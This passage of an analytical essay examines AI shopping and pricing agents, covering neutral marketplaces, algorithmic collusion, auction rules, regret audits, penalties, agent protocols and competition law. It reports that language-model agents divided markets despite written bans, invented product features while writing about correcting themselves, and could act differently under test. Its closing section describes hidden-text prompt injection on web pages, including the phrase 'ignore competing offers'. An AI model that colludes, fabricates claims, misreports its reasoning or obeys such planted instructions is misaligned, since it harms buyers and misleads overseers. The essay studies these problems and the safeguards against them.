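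But the example doesn't refute the premise. If the marketplace hid the independent seller's kettle, it could sell its own for 15 and earn 6 per sale instead of 1.56, and buyers would again gain nothing. The marketplace's kettle helps buyers as long as they can see both kettles, and the harm comes from the marketplace's control over what they see. Giving the ranking to a party with no stake, while letting the marketplace keep selling, would preserve the price of 15.56. Hagiu and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to be careful about full separation, but a weaker objection to a neutral ranking.

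### Several loyal agents

Competition might remove the gain if buyers could switch intermediaries easily. In the earlier example, a marketplace that quietly sold its top places lost money only if more than about 23% of its trade left. People often stay with a bad service because switching is a nuisance, but software could switch in seconds. Rothschild and colleagues expect that easy switching could lead to fierce competition between intermediaries. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that loyal agents could watch matchmakers for predatory behaviour and combine several services, so users would not have to leave one to join another.

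A buyer could also give the same request to two agents from different companies. If one recommends the offer at 16 and the other finds the offer at 10, the buyer has caught the first one steering. If most buyers did this, steering would probably be unprofitable, and much of the case for neutral infrastructure would disappear.

Competition may not produce loyal agents. Suppose an honest assistant charges $20 a month, while a rival is free and earns $3 on each of ten purchases it steers that month. A buyer who overpays by $6 on each purchase loses $60 but notices only the $20 saved on the subscription. As long as buyers can't see the steering, competition favours the assistant that steers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that makers of loyal agents would face the same incentives as other companies and might later change course.

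An agent also becomes harder to replace as it learns about its user. Kapoor and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can draw on all of a user's past conversations, which a new assistant can't do. They want governments to make this data portable from the start. Someone who uses two agents from the beginning would partly avoid the problem, but would have to tell two companies about their life.

Even a loyal agent that switches freely can save its buyer money only if another marketplace has lower prices. Some platforms have used price parity clauses, which forbid sellers to charge less elsewhere. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that a ranking based on past sales can have the same effect without a contract. In the worked market, a new marketplace that took 2% instead of 10% would let sellers break even at 9.18 instead of 10. But a seller that charged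 9.18 there would lose sales on the established marketplace, which would lower its ranking. It may therefore prefer to charge 10 on both, and the buyer's agent would then have no reason to switch.

So competition can remove the gain, but only if agents are loyal, buyers can compare them and sellers are free to charge less elsewhere. These conditions might hold, but they aren't guaranteed, so the premise is easier to defend as the claim that competition doesn't reliably remove the gain.

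### Fines and automated overseers

Slow punishment can still deter if it is large enough. A marketplace that gains 30 a day by secretly selling its top places gains 32,850 over three years. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 131,400 to make the scheme unprofitable on average. The maximum British fine, 10% of annual turnover, would be only 4,745 if the marketplace had no other business. Damages claims could add to this, and the maximum would be higher for a large group. The premise is therefore more convincing about punishment being too rare or too small than about it being too late.

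Delay still matters because people keep paying in the meantime. Google introduced its Unified Pricing Rules in 2019, and the decision that publishers should be free of them came in September 2026.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a much faster system. They have in mind the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many researchers attribute to automated trading. In their design, AI overseers watch trades as they happen, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. A second automated layer can freeze an account or a transaction while it gathers data. People review only the cases that are new, complex or especially important. The system relies on records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

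Quick enforcement by overseers could work well against fraud or a malfunctioning agent. Collusion and steering are harder to catch, because a perfect record of trades at a price of 16 doesn't show what independent sellers would have charged, or whether the buyer would have preferred another offer. Somebody also has to run the overseers, and a marketplace that did so would be policing its own ranking. The objection therefore partly supports the argument, because quick enforcement would require the records to be held by a party without a stake.

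### Who pays and who governs

The fifth premise has the least evidence behind it. Open systems for software agents have struggled to pay for themselves, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025). The Semantic Web was an attempt, begun in 2001, to label web content so that programs could understand it. The paper attributes its failure to a lack of revenue to maintain the shared vocabularies. Early standards for communication between agents had no built-in way to pay. Established payment companies are now filling this gap, for example with the protocol Stripe launched with OpenAI. They can fund shared infrastructure because they expect to earn from it.

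An operator can cover its costs without having a stake in who wins. If a directory, message service and payment system for the market in the worked example cost 20 a day to run, a fee of 0.20 on each of 100 units would pay for them. The competitive price would be 9.20, compared with 10 under the 10% commission. But a rival marketplace could attract buyers by spending part of its commission on free delivery or refunds. The neutral operator would also need money before the first trade, and whoever provided it would probably want a say in the rules.

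Established companies can influence the rules even if nobody sells them influence. An open web of agents requires wide agreement on standards, as Rothschild and colleagues acknowledge, and large firms can send more engineers to the meetings. They can also threaten not to adopt a standard, which would be much less useful without them. Suppose a committee of established shops requires every merchant to supply two years of data on returned goods. The rule names nobody, so it would pass the name-swap test, and it might even help buyers, but it would keep out every shop less than two years old.

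Keeping each service small may be part of the answer. Kapoor and colleagues propose independent clearinghouses that would secure transactions between agents, watch for fraud and collusion, and help people whose agents have been cheated. They think clearinghouses would not become the new platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. But a clearinghouse could add others later. If it saw every trade, it would be well placed to sell market data, then pricing advice and eventually a ranking.

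A charter could forbid this expansion, and public bodies could write some of the standards, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. But someone would still have to enforce the charter and resist pressure to change it. It seems plausible that people can build a narrow service that has no stake of its own, but much less certain that they can keep it that way for decades.

### Danish concrete

Even if all five premises were true, the two sellers could still charge 16 on a perfectly neutral marketplace. The operator would treat them alike and deliver their offers honestly, but their customers would overpay. Openness could make this worse by helping each seller notice when the other cuts its price.

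*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes what seems to be a similar case in Denmark. Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete published their list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts, averaging roughly a quarter to a third of the list price. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish what each firm actually charged. It hoped that builders would shop around and push prices down.

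Average prices instead rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. The change was clearest at four plants serving the city of Aarhus. Their prices for one grade of concrete rose by 20% to 25% between April and July, soon after the first figures came out. Their prices also moved closer together. Early in the period some were as much as 30% away from the average, but by the end they were within about 2% to 4% of it. The largest discounts had disappeared. The authority stopped publishing the figures in 1996.

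A building recovery is the obvious alternative explanation, but plants are unlikely to have been short of capacity. Although concrete output rose almost 20% from 1993 to 1994, it was still lower than in 1991. In 1987, plants used only about 41% of their capacity to produce over 50% more than in 1994. Wages were flat, and cement became cheaper.

Albaek and colleagues could not compare these prices with prices before 1994 or in regions where the authority published nothing, so the recovery might explain some of the rise. But differences between regions suggest that publication mattered too. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants already had few close competitors.

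The firms' trade association could hardly have done the same job because, as Albaek and colleagues point out, a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them to its competitors. The authority worked from invoices and had no reason to favour any firm, so the producers could believe its figures. A neutral operator's reports could be especially useful to a cartel for the same reason.

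This objection rules out a market that publishes everything, but an operator can be neutral and still hide each seller's discounts from the others. That treats all sellers alike and keeps their information separate, as promised. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, hiding one agent's past prices from the other removed most of the markup over the competitive price. An auditor could still inspect the complete record.

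When agents do the shopping, sellers have limited ability to keep prices secret from rivals, because a seller can, at almost no cost, send an agent that poses as a buyer and asks a rival for a quote. Discounts that depend on a real purchase or a long relationship would be harder to discover this way, but they would also be harder for honest buyers to compare.

### Sending buyers to whoever cuts the price

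An operator can make a cartel harder to run by keeping prices private, and it could also try to break the cartel. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study marketplaces whose rules show a seller to more buyers when it cuts its price. An earlier version (2020) sets out these rules in detail.

The simplest rule is to show buyers only the cheapest offers. This would change nothing in the worked example, because buyers there already choose the cheaper seller. The two sellers could still hold the price at 16 with a discount factor of at least 1/2, because a seller that cuts its price still expects its rival to drop to 10 the next day. The 2020 paper derives the same threshold for two sellers when only one is shown.

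The stronger rule protects the price-cutter from that retaliation. The seller that wins the display today keeps it tomorrow, as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3, and demand falls evenly from 100 units at a price of 10 to 80 at 16. If Seller A cuts its price to 13, it sells 90 units and earns 243. To take the display back, its rival would have to charge less than 10 and lose money on every sale.

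| Seller A's daily profit | Both stay at 16 | A cuts to 13, ordinary market | A cuts to 13, protected display |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 216 | 243 | 243 |
| Each later day, if the rival drops to 10 | – | 0 | 243 |
| Each later day, if the rival stays at 16 | 216 | 243 | 243 |

Under the rule, A earns more by cutting its price than by staying in the cartel, both on the first day and on every later day, so greater patience no longer gives it a reason to stay at 16.

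A determined rival might accept a small loss and charge 9.99 to restore discipline. A margin of 13 would rule this out, because the rival would have to charge a negative price. Either seller could then secure 243 a day whatever the other did. They can't both earn that much from a cartel that makes 432 a day in total, so at least one always has a reason to leave. The proof in the 2020 paper works the same way and shows that, with a large enough margin, sellers can't sustain any price above cost, however patient they are.

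Johnson and colleagues also tested the rules on pairs of Q-learning programs. When the products were clearly different, showing every buyer only the cheaper one lowered prices by 7% but left buyers about 7% worse off, because they lost the choice. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and buyers gained 35%. The stronger rule lowered prices further and sometimes raised buyers' gains above 75%. Language models may not respond in the same way, and Keppo and colleagues note that such remedies target the behaviour of Q-learning.

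The 2023 article says that achieving these gains may require treating sellers "in a nonneutral fashion". Two sellers charging the same price today can get different treatment, but the difference depends on what each charged before, not on who it is or what it pays the operator. A published rule of this kind is compatible with neutrality in the strict sense, so the result is an objection to a passive operator more than to a neutral one.

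The rule's drawback is that it can hide a more efficient newcomer from buyers. With A protected at 13 and a margin of 3, a newcomer offering 11 would stay hidden, and buyers would pay 2 more than they had to. A smaller margin would let the newcomer in but would also make it easier to retaliate against price-cutters.

An operator could use the same power to help sellers. Friedler, Fu and colleagues (2025) model a market in which sellers keep undercutting each other and never reach a stable price. The platform can stabilise the price by giving one seller prominence. That isn't necessarily bad for buyers, but it gives a marketplace a way to end a price war.

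It therefore matters how the operator earns its money. In the worked market, breaking the cartel would cost the operator money under the 10% commission but earn it money under the flat fee. Under the flat fee, the operator has no reason to prefer either seller, but it does have a reason to want low prices.

### The version that survives

The argument doesn't show that every intermediary should be neutral. A shopping assistant is supposed to take its user's side, and a marketplace's own products can keep other sellers' prices down.

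A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If agents can't avoid a shared service and can't easily check how it treats them, its operator should follow published rules and earn the same whoever wins a trade. This applies most clearly to operators that rank offers, deliver messages or hold the records of trades. The operator should keep rivals' discounts private, and it may reward sellers for cutting prices as long as the same rule applies to all of them. A flat fee per unit would suit such an operator better than a percentage of the price.

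This version is a stronger case against steering than against collusion. An operator without a stake has no reason to send a buyer to the offer at 16. It also has no reason of its own to help two sellers both charge 16, but its neutrality alone doesn't stop them from doing so.

The case for neutral infrastructure is weaker where buyers have loyal agents that can compare several intermediaries and switch between them. It also depends on finding an operator that can cover its costs and stay independent of the largest traders. If no operator can do both, the realistic alternative is one that has a stake in the market but is bound by rules and watched by a monitor, as the court chose for Google.

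## Market rules and audits that make coordination harder

Someone has to choose the rules a market operator enforces, even if the operator is neutral or monitored. Some rules change how trading works, while others limit what agents may do or let outsiders check what they do. Several of these rules make one form of coordination harder but another easier.

### Fees and ownership

A flat fee per unit removes the operator's gain from high prices, as the worked market showed. It also removes the 0.60 the marketplace gains when an assistant steers a buyer to the offer at 16. However, the sellers can still collude, and the assistant can still take 3 from the expensive seller.

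The main drawback of a flat fee is its effect on cheap goods. A fee of 1 raises the price of an item from 2 to 3, while a 10% commission raises it only to 2.22. An item priced at 200 would rise to 201 with the fee and 222.22 with the commission. An operator could vary the fee by parcel size or product type, as long as it didn't depend on the price, but sellers would then have a reason to argue about which type their products belong to.

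Structural separation removes a marketplace's reason to favour its own products or to study its sellers' data in order to compete with them. It does nothing to stop sellers from colluding with each other, and a separated marketplace can still sell the top places in its ranking. Separation can also cost buyers money, as the kettle example showed, unless only the ranking moves to an independent party.

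### Trading in batches

An operator can also make tacit collusion harder by slowing the market down. For example, sellers could submit sealed offers, which the operator opens together at noon, and the prices would hold until noon the next day. Such batches limit how often sellers' agents can signal and how quickly they can retaliate. Economists have also proposed batches for stock exchanges, where traders spend heavily to be microseconds faster than each other.

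Suppose the two sellers in the worked example both charge 12 and each earn 84 a day. One wants them both to charge 16, so it raises its own price first as an invitation. If prices can change at any moment, it can do this for a minute and lose only about 0.06 in profit if the other doesn't follow. With daily batches, it would lose all 84. The attempt may still be worthwhile, since each seller would earn 132 more a day at 16, but the seller can't repeat it hundreds of times a night.

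Batches delay retaliation too, but daily batches would rarely be enough to break a cartel. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, the operator would have to space batches 14 days apart to make undercutting worthwhile in a market with two sellers, 8 days apart with three and 3 days apart with ten. A three-day wait might be acceptable to a company buying office supplies, but not to someone who needs a taxi.

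Even short batches could help against one kind of steering. Bansal and colleagues found in their simulation that agents tend to accept the first offer. An operator can't exploit that habit if all the offers arrive together, though it still has to list them in some order. These are calculations and inferences from the worked market and the simulation, and an experiment with language models might give different results.

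### What bidders learn after an auction

A market that trades in sealed batches is a series of auctions, so the rule that sets the winner's price also matters. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. Bids were in steps of 0.05, and each program kept one score for each possible bid. It had no memory of individual rounds, so it couldn't learn to punish its rival. The results come from 1,000 runs of a million auctions each.

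The programs learned to bid close to 1, the competitive result, when the winner paid the second-highest bid, but their bids settled at an average of 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid. In the second case, the buyers are colluding, and the seller gets about a quarter of what the item is worth to them.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations and found that the most important was the incentive in a first-price auction to bid only just above the rival. Suppose both programs bid 0.20 and one then tries something higher. In the first-price auction, it learns to bid 0.25, because anything more is wasted. In the second-price auction, it still pays 0.20 when it bids more, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid again. The losing program meanwhile starts trying other bids, and the two are more likely to return to low bids in the first-price auction. Adding a third bidder raised the seller's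 revenue but did not eliminate the low bids.

The remedy was to tell both bidders after each auction the lowest bid that would have won, which raised bids to the competitive level. Suppose the two programs have moved from bidding 0.30 to bidding 0.40. Each still has a good score for 0.30 from when its rival also bid 0.30, so it would otherwise try to go back. The added information lets it work out that 0.30 would now have won nothing, and it lowers that score. Google began giving buyers the same figure when it switched its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

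The low bids may be a fragile result. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) reproduced the low bids, but they disappeared when the Q-learning programs used other settings or faced other common learning methods. This matches the finding that mixed pairs of pricing agents often overcharge less. The paper offers another explanation for the revenue that some advertising exchanges lost after switching to first-price auctions. Firms that bid for advertisers often maximize the return on each dollar spent, (value − price) / price, instead of total profit. When they do this and there are few bidders, a first-price auction brings in less revenue than a second-price auction, even without collusion.

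If the effect is real, choosing an auction format involves a trade-off. The second-price auction resists this kind of coordination among bidders, but its auctioneer can invent a bid just below the winner's. The sealed first-price auction is the one that an auctioneer can't secretly rig, as Akbarpour and Li showed, but learning agents settled on low bids in that format.

A first-price auction with feedback seems to solve both problems if the feedback is accurate, but the auctioneer supplies it and can lie. Suppose the winner bid 0.50 and its rival bid 0.30. The auctioneer can charge the correct 0.50 but report that winning required 0.45, so the winner will bid more than it needs to next time. Akbarpour and Li's result concerns a single auction, so it doesn't rule out this lie. Bidders would need a way to check the figure, for example by locking their bids in advance and opening them all afterwards,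 or through a monitor with access to the records.

Honest feedback also carries a risk, because it reveals how high a rival bid, and a deliberate cartel needs that information to catch members who break the agreement. Publishing the prices of concrete in Denmark seems to have helped producers raise them, while these programs used similar information to compete. The programs may have competed because they couldn't remember what a rival had done and punish it, which a language model that reads the whole record could do.

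### A written ban and an enforced one

An operator might forbid agents to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with automatic penalties. Two agents each ran a firm and chose how much to make of two products, up to 100 units in total per round. The more of a product the two firms made in total, the lower its price. The agents saw past quantities, prices and profits but could not message each other.

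Collusion in this market means dividing it, so that each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival. Six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of them with the same model on both sides, played under three conditions, with 90 runs in each:

- **No rule.** The agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit and nothing about competition law.
- **Written ban.** Their instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. The text warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions, but an agent that broke the ban lost nothing.
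- **Enforced penalties.** A simple program checked the public record for signs of coordination, such as a firm specialising in one product. A second program followed a published scale of penalties. It began with a warning, continued with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of $200), and could end by suspending the firm. Firms could earn relief by returning to competitive behaviour. Each round, the agents read their own status and their rival's.

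Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of a divided market) to 4 (severe division). They based the score on how far the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with what two independent firms would have done.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
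| Runs scoring 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs scoring 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs scoring 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban (a score of 3.60) than without it (2.93). The penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

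A plausible reason is that the ban left collusion as profitable as before. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the condition for deterrence as

chance of a penalty × expected loss from it ≥ gain from colluding.

The expected loss under the written ban was zero, but fines based on profit can also be too small. Each seller in the worked market gains 216 a day from the high price. If a program detected the collusion on half the days and took that day's entire gain, the seller would lose 108 a day on average and still do better by colluding. To deter collusion, either detection has to be nearly certain or the penalty has to last longer than the violation, as a suspension does.

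Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply consistently. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times.

The fines may not explain the whole effect, because the notices also included advice to diversify across products and showed agents how close they were to regaining good standing. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed. The score also measures much the same things that the program penalised, so two firms could score well by each making some of both products while still producing too little. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rule, but part of that drop may be the fines themselves, so it isn't clear how much customers gained. The experiment also didn't establish how often such a system would fine a firm that specialises because it makes one product more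 cheaply.

### Lower ratings for false claims

A marketplace can penalise sellers through their ratings as well as with fines. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried this on sellers' agents that invent product features, such as "fully waterproof". Invented features can send buyers to the wrong offer, as steering does, though inventing them isn't collusion. Even when the agents were instructed to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

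The marketplace can't check every claim, so the penalty relies on complaints. With the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, it falls each round by

c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

or by nothing if fewer than 7.5% of buyers complain. The constant c sets the overall severity. The allowance of 7.5% protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints, and they kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without the allowance. The middle term makes a top-rated seller lose 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same complaints, because buyers tend to scrutinise a trusted seller less.

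The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They invented much less when the system also gave them a short note, after their rating fell, prompting them to reconsider what they had changed. With the note kept in memory, the share of false features was lower than for agents that received a generic note and no penalty, by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones.

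So penalties may work on language models mainly when something links the loss to the agent's own conduct. In Cahyono's experiment with code reviewers, GPT-6-Luna agents likewise colluded much less after a penalty that named the violation than after an unexplained one. In Yang and colleagues' design, the seller's own agent has to include the note. The marketplace can't rely on the agent to do so, but still protects buyers by sending fewer of them to low-rated sellers.

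Ratings do little to stop a cartel, because customers who see a price of 16 everywhere have no reason to complain about any one seller. The colluding sellers could also use ratings against a rival that undercuts them, by sending agents to buy from it and then complain.

### Auditing a seller's own record

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses sales records to detect collusion that customers don't notice. The test relies on the fact that a colluding seller passes up profit today by not undercutting its rivals. For each price the seller has charged, the auditor calculates whether another price would have earned more on the same occasions. The seller's regret is the average extra profit per period it would have earned with the best replacement for each price. A seller that responds well to its market should have a regret close to zero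 once it has had time to learn.

Suppose a seller's product differs slightly from its rivals', so it keeps some customers when it charges more. Each unit costs the seller 10, with 9 for the goods and a flat fee of 1. The seller can charge 12, 14 or 16. Its record covers three busy days and two quiet ones, and the last three columns show what it would have earned at each price if its rivals had kept their prices the same.

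| Day | Price charged | Units sold | Profit | At 12 | At 14 | At 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 | 240 | 180 | 280 | 240 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 240 | 180 | 280 | 240 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 240 | 180 | 280 | 240 |
| 4 | 12 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Replacing 16 with 14 would have earned the seller another 40 on each busy day. No replacement for 12 would have helped. The regret is therefore

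(40 + 40 + 40 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 24 a day.

Five days prove little, but if the gap persisted over a long record, the seller would fail.

A simpler test would compare the seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging a single price throughout. The best single price is 14, which would have earned 880 over the five days. The seller earned 920, so it would pass, because its sensible price cut on quiet days makes up for what it gave up on busy ones. Replacing each price separately lets a seller use what it knows about demand, but prevents the gains from doing so from hiding collusion.

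This audit has some advantages over Harrington's proposal to test a program on invented price histories. Hartline and colleagues point out that nobody can try more than a small share of the possible histories, and that a program might behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Their audit uses records of real trade and doesn't require the code. A seller can pass it whatever its rivals do. The audit would also catch Tran and Yu's trained agents that kept prices high without punishing a rival, because those agents could have profited by undercutting.

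The test may also give regulators a workable way to order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions, something Judge Breyer did not see how to do. They could require low regret, which leaves little room for keeping a price high today to influence what rivals charge tomorrow. A marketplace that recommends prices could use the same test to check whether its advice serves each seller's own interest.

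In practice, nobody knows what the seller would have sold at 14 on day 1, so its program has to occasionally try other prices at random and record the probability of choosing each one. These trials cost the seller a little profit. If the program charges 14 on one busy day in ten, the auditor gives each of those days ten times the weight. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the program have some chance of charging every possible price.

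The audit's main weakness is that it depends on the seller's costs. An auditor who knows only a range has to use the cost that makes the seller look best. In the example, the regret disappears if each unit costs 11.34 instead of 10, so an auditor who couldn't rule out 11.34 would have to pass the seller. The experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirm that a regulator with very limited knowledge of costs may fail to detect high prices. Sellers could also agree to ignore information that would have led them to charge less. And a seller that profits from a marketplace's biased ranking would pass, because it is maximizing its own profit.

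A badly designed pricing program can fail an audit without any collusion. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to hold sellers to the audit's standard because algorithms that meet it already exist, but a court might hesitate to treat a pricing mistake as an offence.

An agent's written reasoning is unreliable evidence that it acted independently. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents that knew about the rating penalty often wrote about correcting themselves while they kept inventing features.

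### What a proof establishes

A seller or marketplace could prove how its program reached each decision instead of waiting for an audit. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists several techniques, such as making a model's output exactly repeatable, running it on hardware that certifies what it ran, and using zero-knowledge proofs, which let others confirm a calculation without seeing its private inputs. A marketplace could use these techniques to show that it ran its published ranking program, and a pricing service like RealPage's could use them to show that it left out rivals' private data.

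Such proofs don't establish that the inputs were accurate or the rule fair. A marketplace can faithfully run a program that ranks offers by the commission they earn. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* similarly notes that agents can comply with a badly designed rule and still do harm. "Verifiable" can also mean less than buyers might assume. In *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), which describes a simulated market for testing agents, it means that someone can reconstruct and rescore the records, not that the system is secure.

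Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, uses a theoretical model to separate proof that a seller followed its rule from proof of what the seller knows. Suppose the seller's agent has promised to leave the buyer 20% of the product's value. It estimates the value at 20 and charges 16. The buyer's agent also insists on 20% but estimates the value at 18, so it will pay no more than 14.40. Both agents apply the same rule and no sale takes place. They can trade only if

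(1 − share promised) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − share required) × buyer's estimate.

Proof that the seller kept its promise would show that 16 is 80% of the seller's estimate, but not that the estimate is right. If the seller proves that it holds data suggesting a high value, the buyer's agent might raise its own estimate to 20 and accept the price of 16. The proof would then have made the sale possible, but it would also have made the buyer willing to pay more.

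Xie concludes that sellers may provide too much proof when its main effect is to justify higher prices, but too little proof of restraint, because they pay for it while buyers save the cost of checking. Proof of restraint can benefit both sides. In one of Xie's numerical examples, it leads the buyer to set a less defensive limit and the seller to price less aggressively, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. Nobody has tested these predictions on real transactions.

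Verification might also help a cartel, a case that Xie's main model doesn't cover because it has only one seller and one buyer. If two sellers could each prove that its agent would charge 16 until the other undercut it, and 10 afterwards, they would have less need to trust each other. Auditors should therefore be able to check pricing programs, but competitors probably shouldn't.

### Protocols for agents' trade

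Companies have published several shared formats that agents can use to communicate, prove what they are authorized to do, and make payments. Bansal and colleagues and *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' purchases, describe the main ones. The table adds the two shopping protocols that OpenAI and Google helped develop.

| Protocol | Introduced by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Connecting agents to tools and data |
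| Agent2Agent | Google | Finding other agents and working with them |
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Messages between agents |
| Agent Network Protocol | Researchers, with support from a community group at the web standards body W3C | Secure messages without a central operator |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, with over 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal | Signed proof of what the user authorised |
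| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent's identity and the user's authorisation |
| Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | The agent's identity and the user's authorisation |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Catalogues, orders and payment |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify, Walmart and others | What a merchant's site lets agents do |

Technology and payment companies introduced most of these protocols. Anthropic and Google have since handed the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. This makes it harder for either company to change its protocol alone, but does little to control how anyone uses it.

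None of the protocols appears to cover ranking. Suppose a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to 16 on a kettle, and the agent picks one at 16 over an identical one at 10 because a seller paid for the recommendation. The agent's identity, the signed authorisation and the payment would all be valid. *RAILS* describes a related gap, in which an agent with valid authorisation pays an honest merchant but leaves its user worse off because the agent asked for the wrong thing.

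A ranking record could fill part of this gap. For each recommendation, it would list the offers considered, any payments from sellers and the reason for the choice, much like the file that Google must now give publishers for each ad. The operator would have to keep sellers' confidential discounts out of the copies that rivals see. Google and OpenAI may be reluctant to add such a record to their protocols, because both sell advertising alongside recommendations.

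*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a platform that would also choose the winners, by running auctions among agents as advertising exchanges do among advertisers. The platform would adjust its auction rules as it assessed the agents' abilities. Participants would then find it hard to tell whether a rule change improved the auction or favoured certain agents, so the platform would need a ranking record even more than an ordinary marketplace does.

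### Measures and forms of coordination

The table compares these measures and two from the earlier experiments: showing buyers whichever seller cuts its price, and wiping agents' memories. "Rivals" covers collusion among sellers or bidders without a hub.

| Measure | Rivals | Hub-and-spoke arrangement | Steering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No | Removes a marketplace's gain from high prices | Removes the gain from dearer sales, not secret payments | Calculation |
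| Structural separation | No | Only if the hub also trades | Ends favouring of own products | Theory, with mixed results for buyers |
| Sealed batches | Slows signals and retaliation | No | Ends the advantage of arriving first | Calculation |
| Second-price auction | Yes, for simple learning programs | No | No, and the auctioneer can invent bids | Simulations that disagree |
| First-price auction with feedback | Yes, for simple learning programs, but may help a deliberate cartel | No | No | Simulation |
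| Written ban | Hardly | Untested | Untested | Experiment with language models |
| Enforced penalties | Yes, against dividing a market | Untested | Untested | Experiment with language models |
| Reputation penalties | No | No | Reduces harm from sellers' false claims | Experiment with language models |
| Regret audit | Yes, if the auditor knows costs well | Can expose advice that costs a client profit | No | Theory and simulation |
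| Proof of execution | No, and may help a cartel | Can show which data a pricing service used | Can show which ranking rule ran | Theory |
| Agent protocols | No | No | No, without a ranking record | Published designs |
| Showing buyers the seller that cuts its price | Yes | Only if the hub wants lower prices | No | Theory and simulation |
| Wiping agents' memories | Sometimes, but public prices can preserve the history | No | No | Experiment on code review |

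## What competition law and regulation reach

A marketplace that earns more when prices are high has little reason to audit its sellers or fine colluding agents unless it has to. Competition law gives authorities some power to force it. The law is strict about agreements between rivals but mostly permits high prices that rivals reach by watching each other. Its rules for intermediaries apply mainly to very large companies.

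### Who is liable for an agent

The European Commission considers a firm liable for the prices its algorithm charges. Its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, quoted in *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), state that an algorithm, like an employee or a consultant, "remains under the firm's control". On this view, if two sellers' agents agree on a price of 16 in a chat that nobody at either firm reads, both firms are liable, even if their owners argue that they never agreed to anything and that the algorithm did it.

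The firm chooses the agent, sets its goal, keeps the profit and can switch the agent off. If blaming the agent were a valid defence, a firm could escape the law by handing its pricing to software, and it would be safest if it never checked what the software did.

But a firm's responsibility for its agent doesn't make everything the agent does illegal. If the two agents only watched each other's prices, their firms are responsible for that, but it would be lawful if employees had done it.

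Prompers and colleagues, who are competition lawyers, expect authorities to focus on whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its agent's behaviour. Telling the agent to obey the law may not be enough, because the agent can put its profit goal first. In the experiment with two firms and two products, a written ban on collusion made almost no difference. A compliance programme may help show that a firm took care, but the lawyers warn that neither the Commission nor the British authority will reduce a fine because of it.

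The UK's Competition and Markets Authority suggested in March 2026 that firms also test how their agents respond to changes in the wording of their instructions. This is useful because a few lines of text had a large effect on prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. But a firm that runs the test and finds its agent avoiding price wars can no longer say that it didn't foresee the result.

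Agents also give competitors a new way to make contact. Text that is invisible to people, such as white letters on a white page, can carry instructions to any agent that reads the page. Prompers and colleagues describe competitors who hide instructions in material they publish regularly, for each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. The competitors would still be communicating even though no person would see the message, and the hidden text would be evidence of that communication.

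A single seller that hides the words "ignore competing offers" on its own page is acting alone, so competition law covers the trick only if the seller is dominant in its market. A small seller might still break consumer law by misleading buyers.

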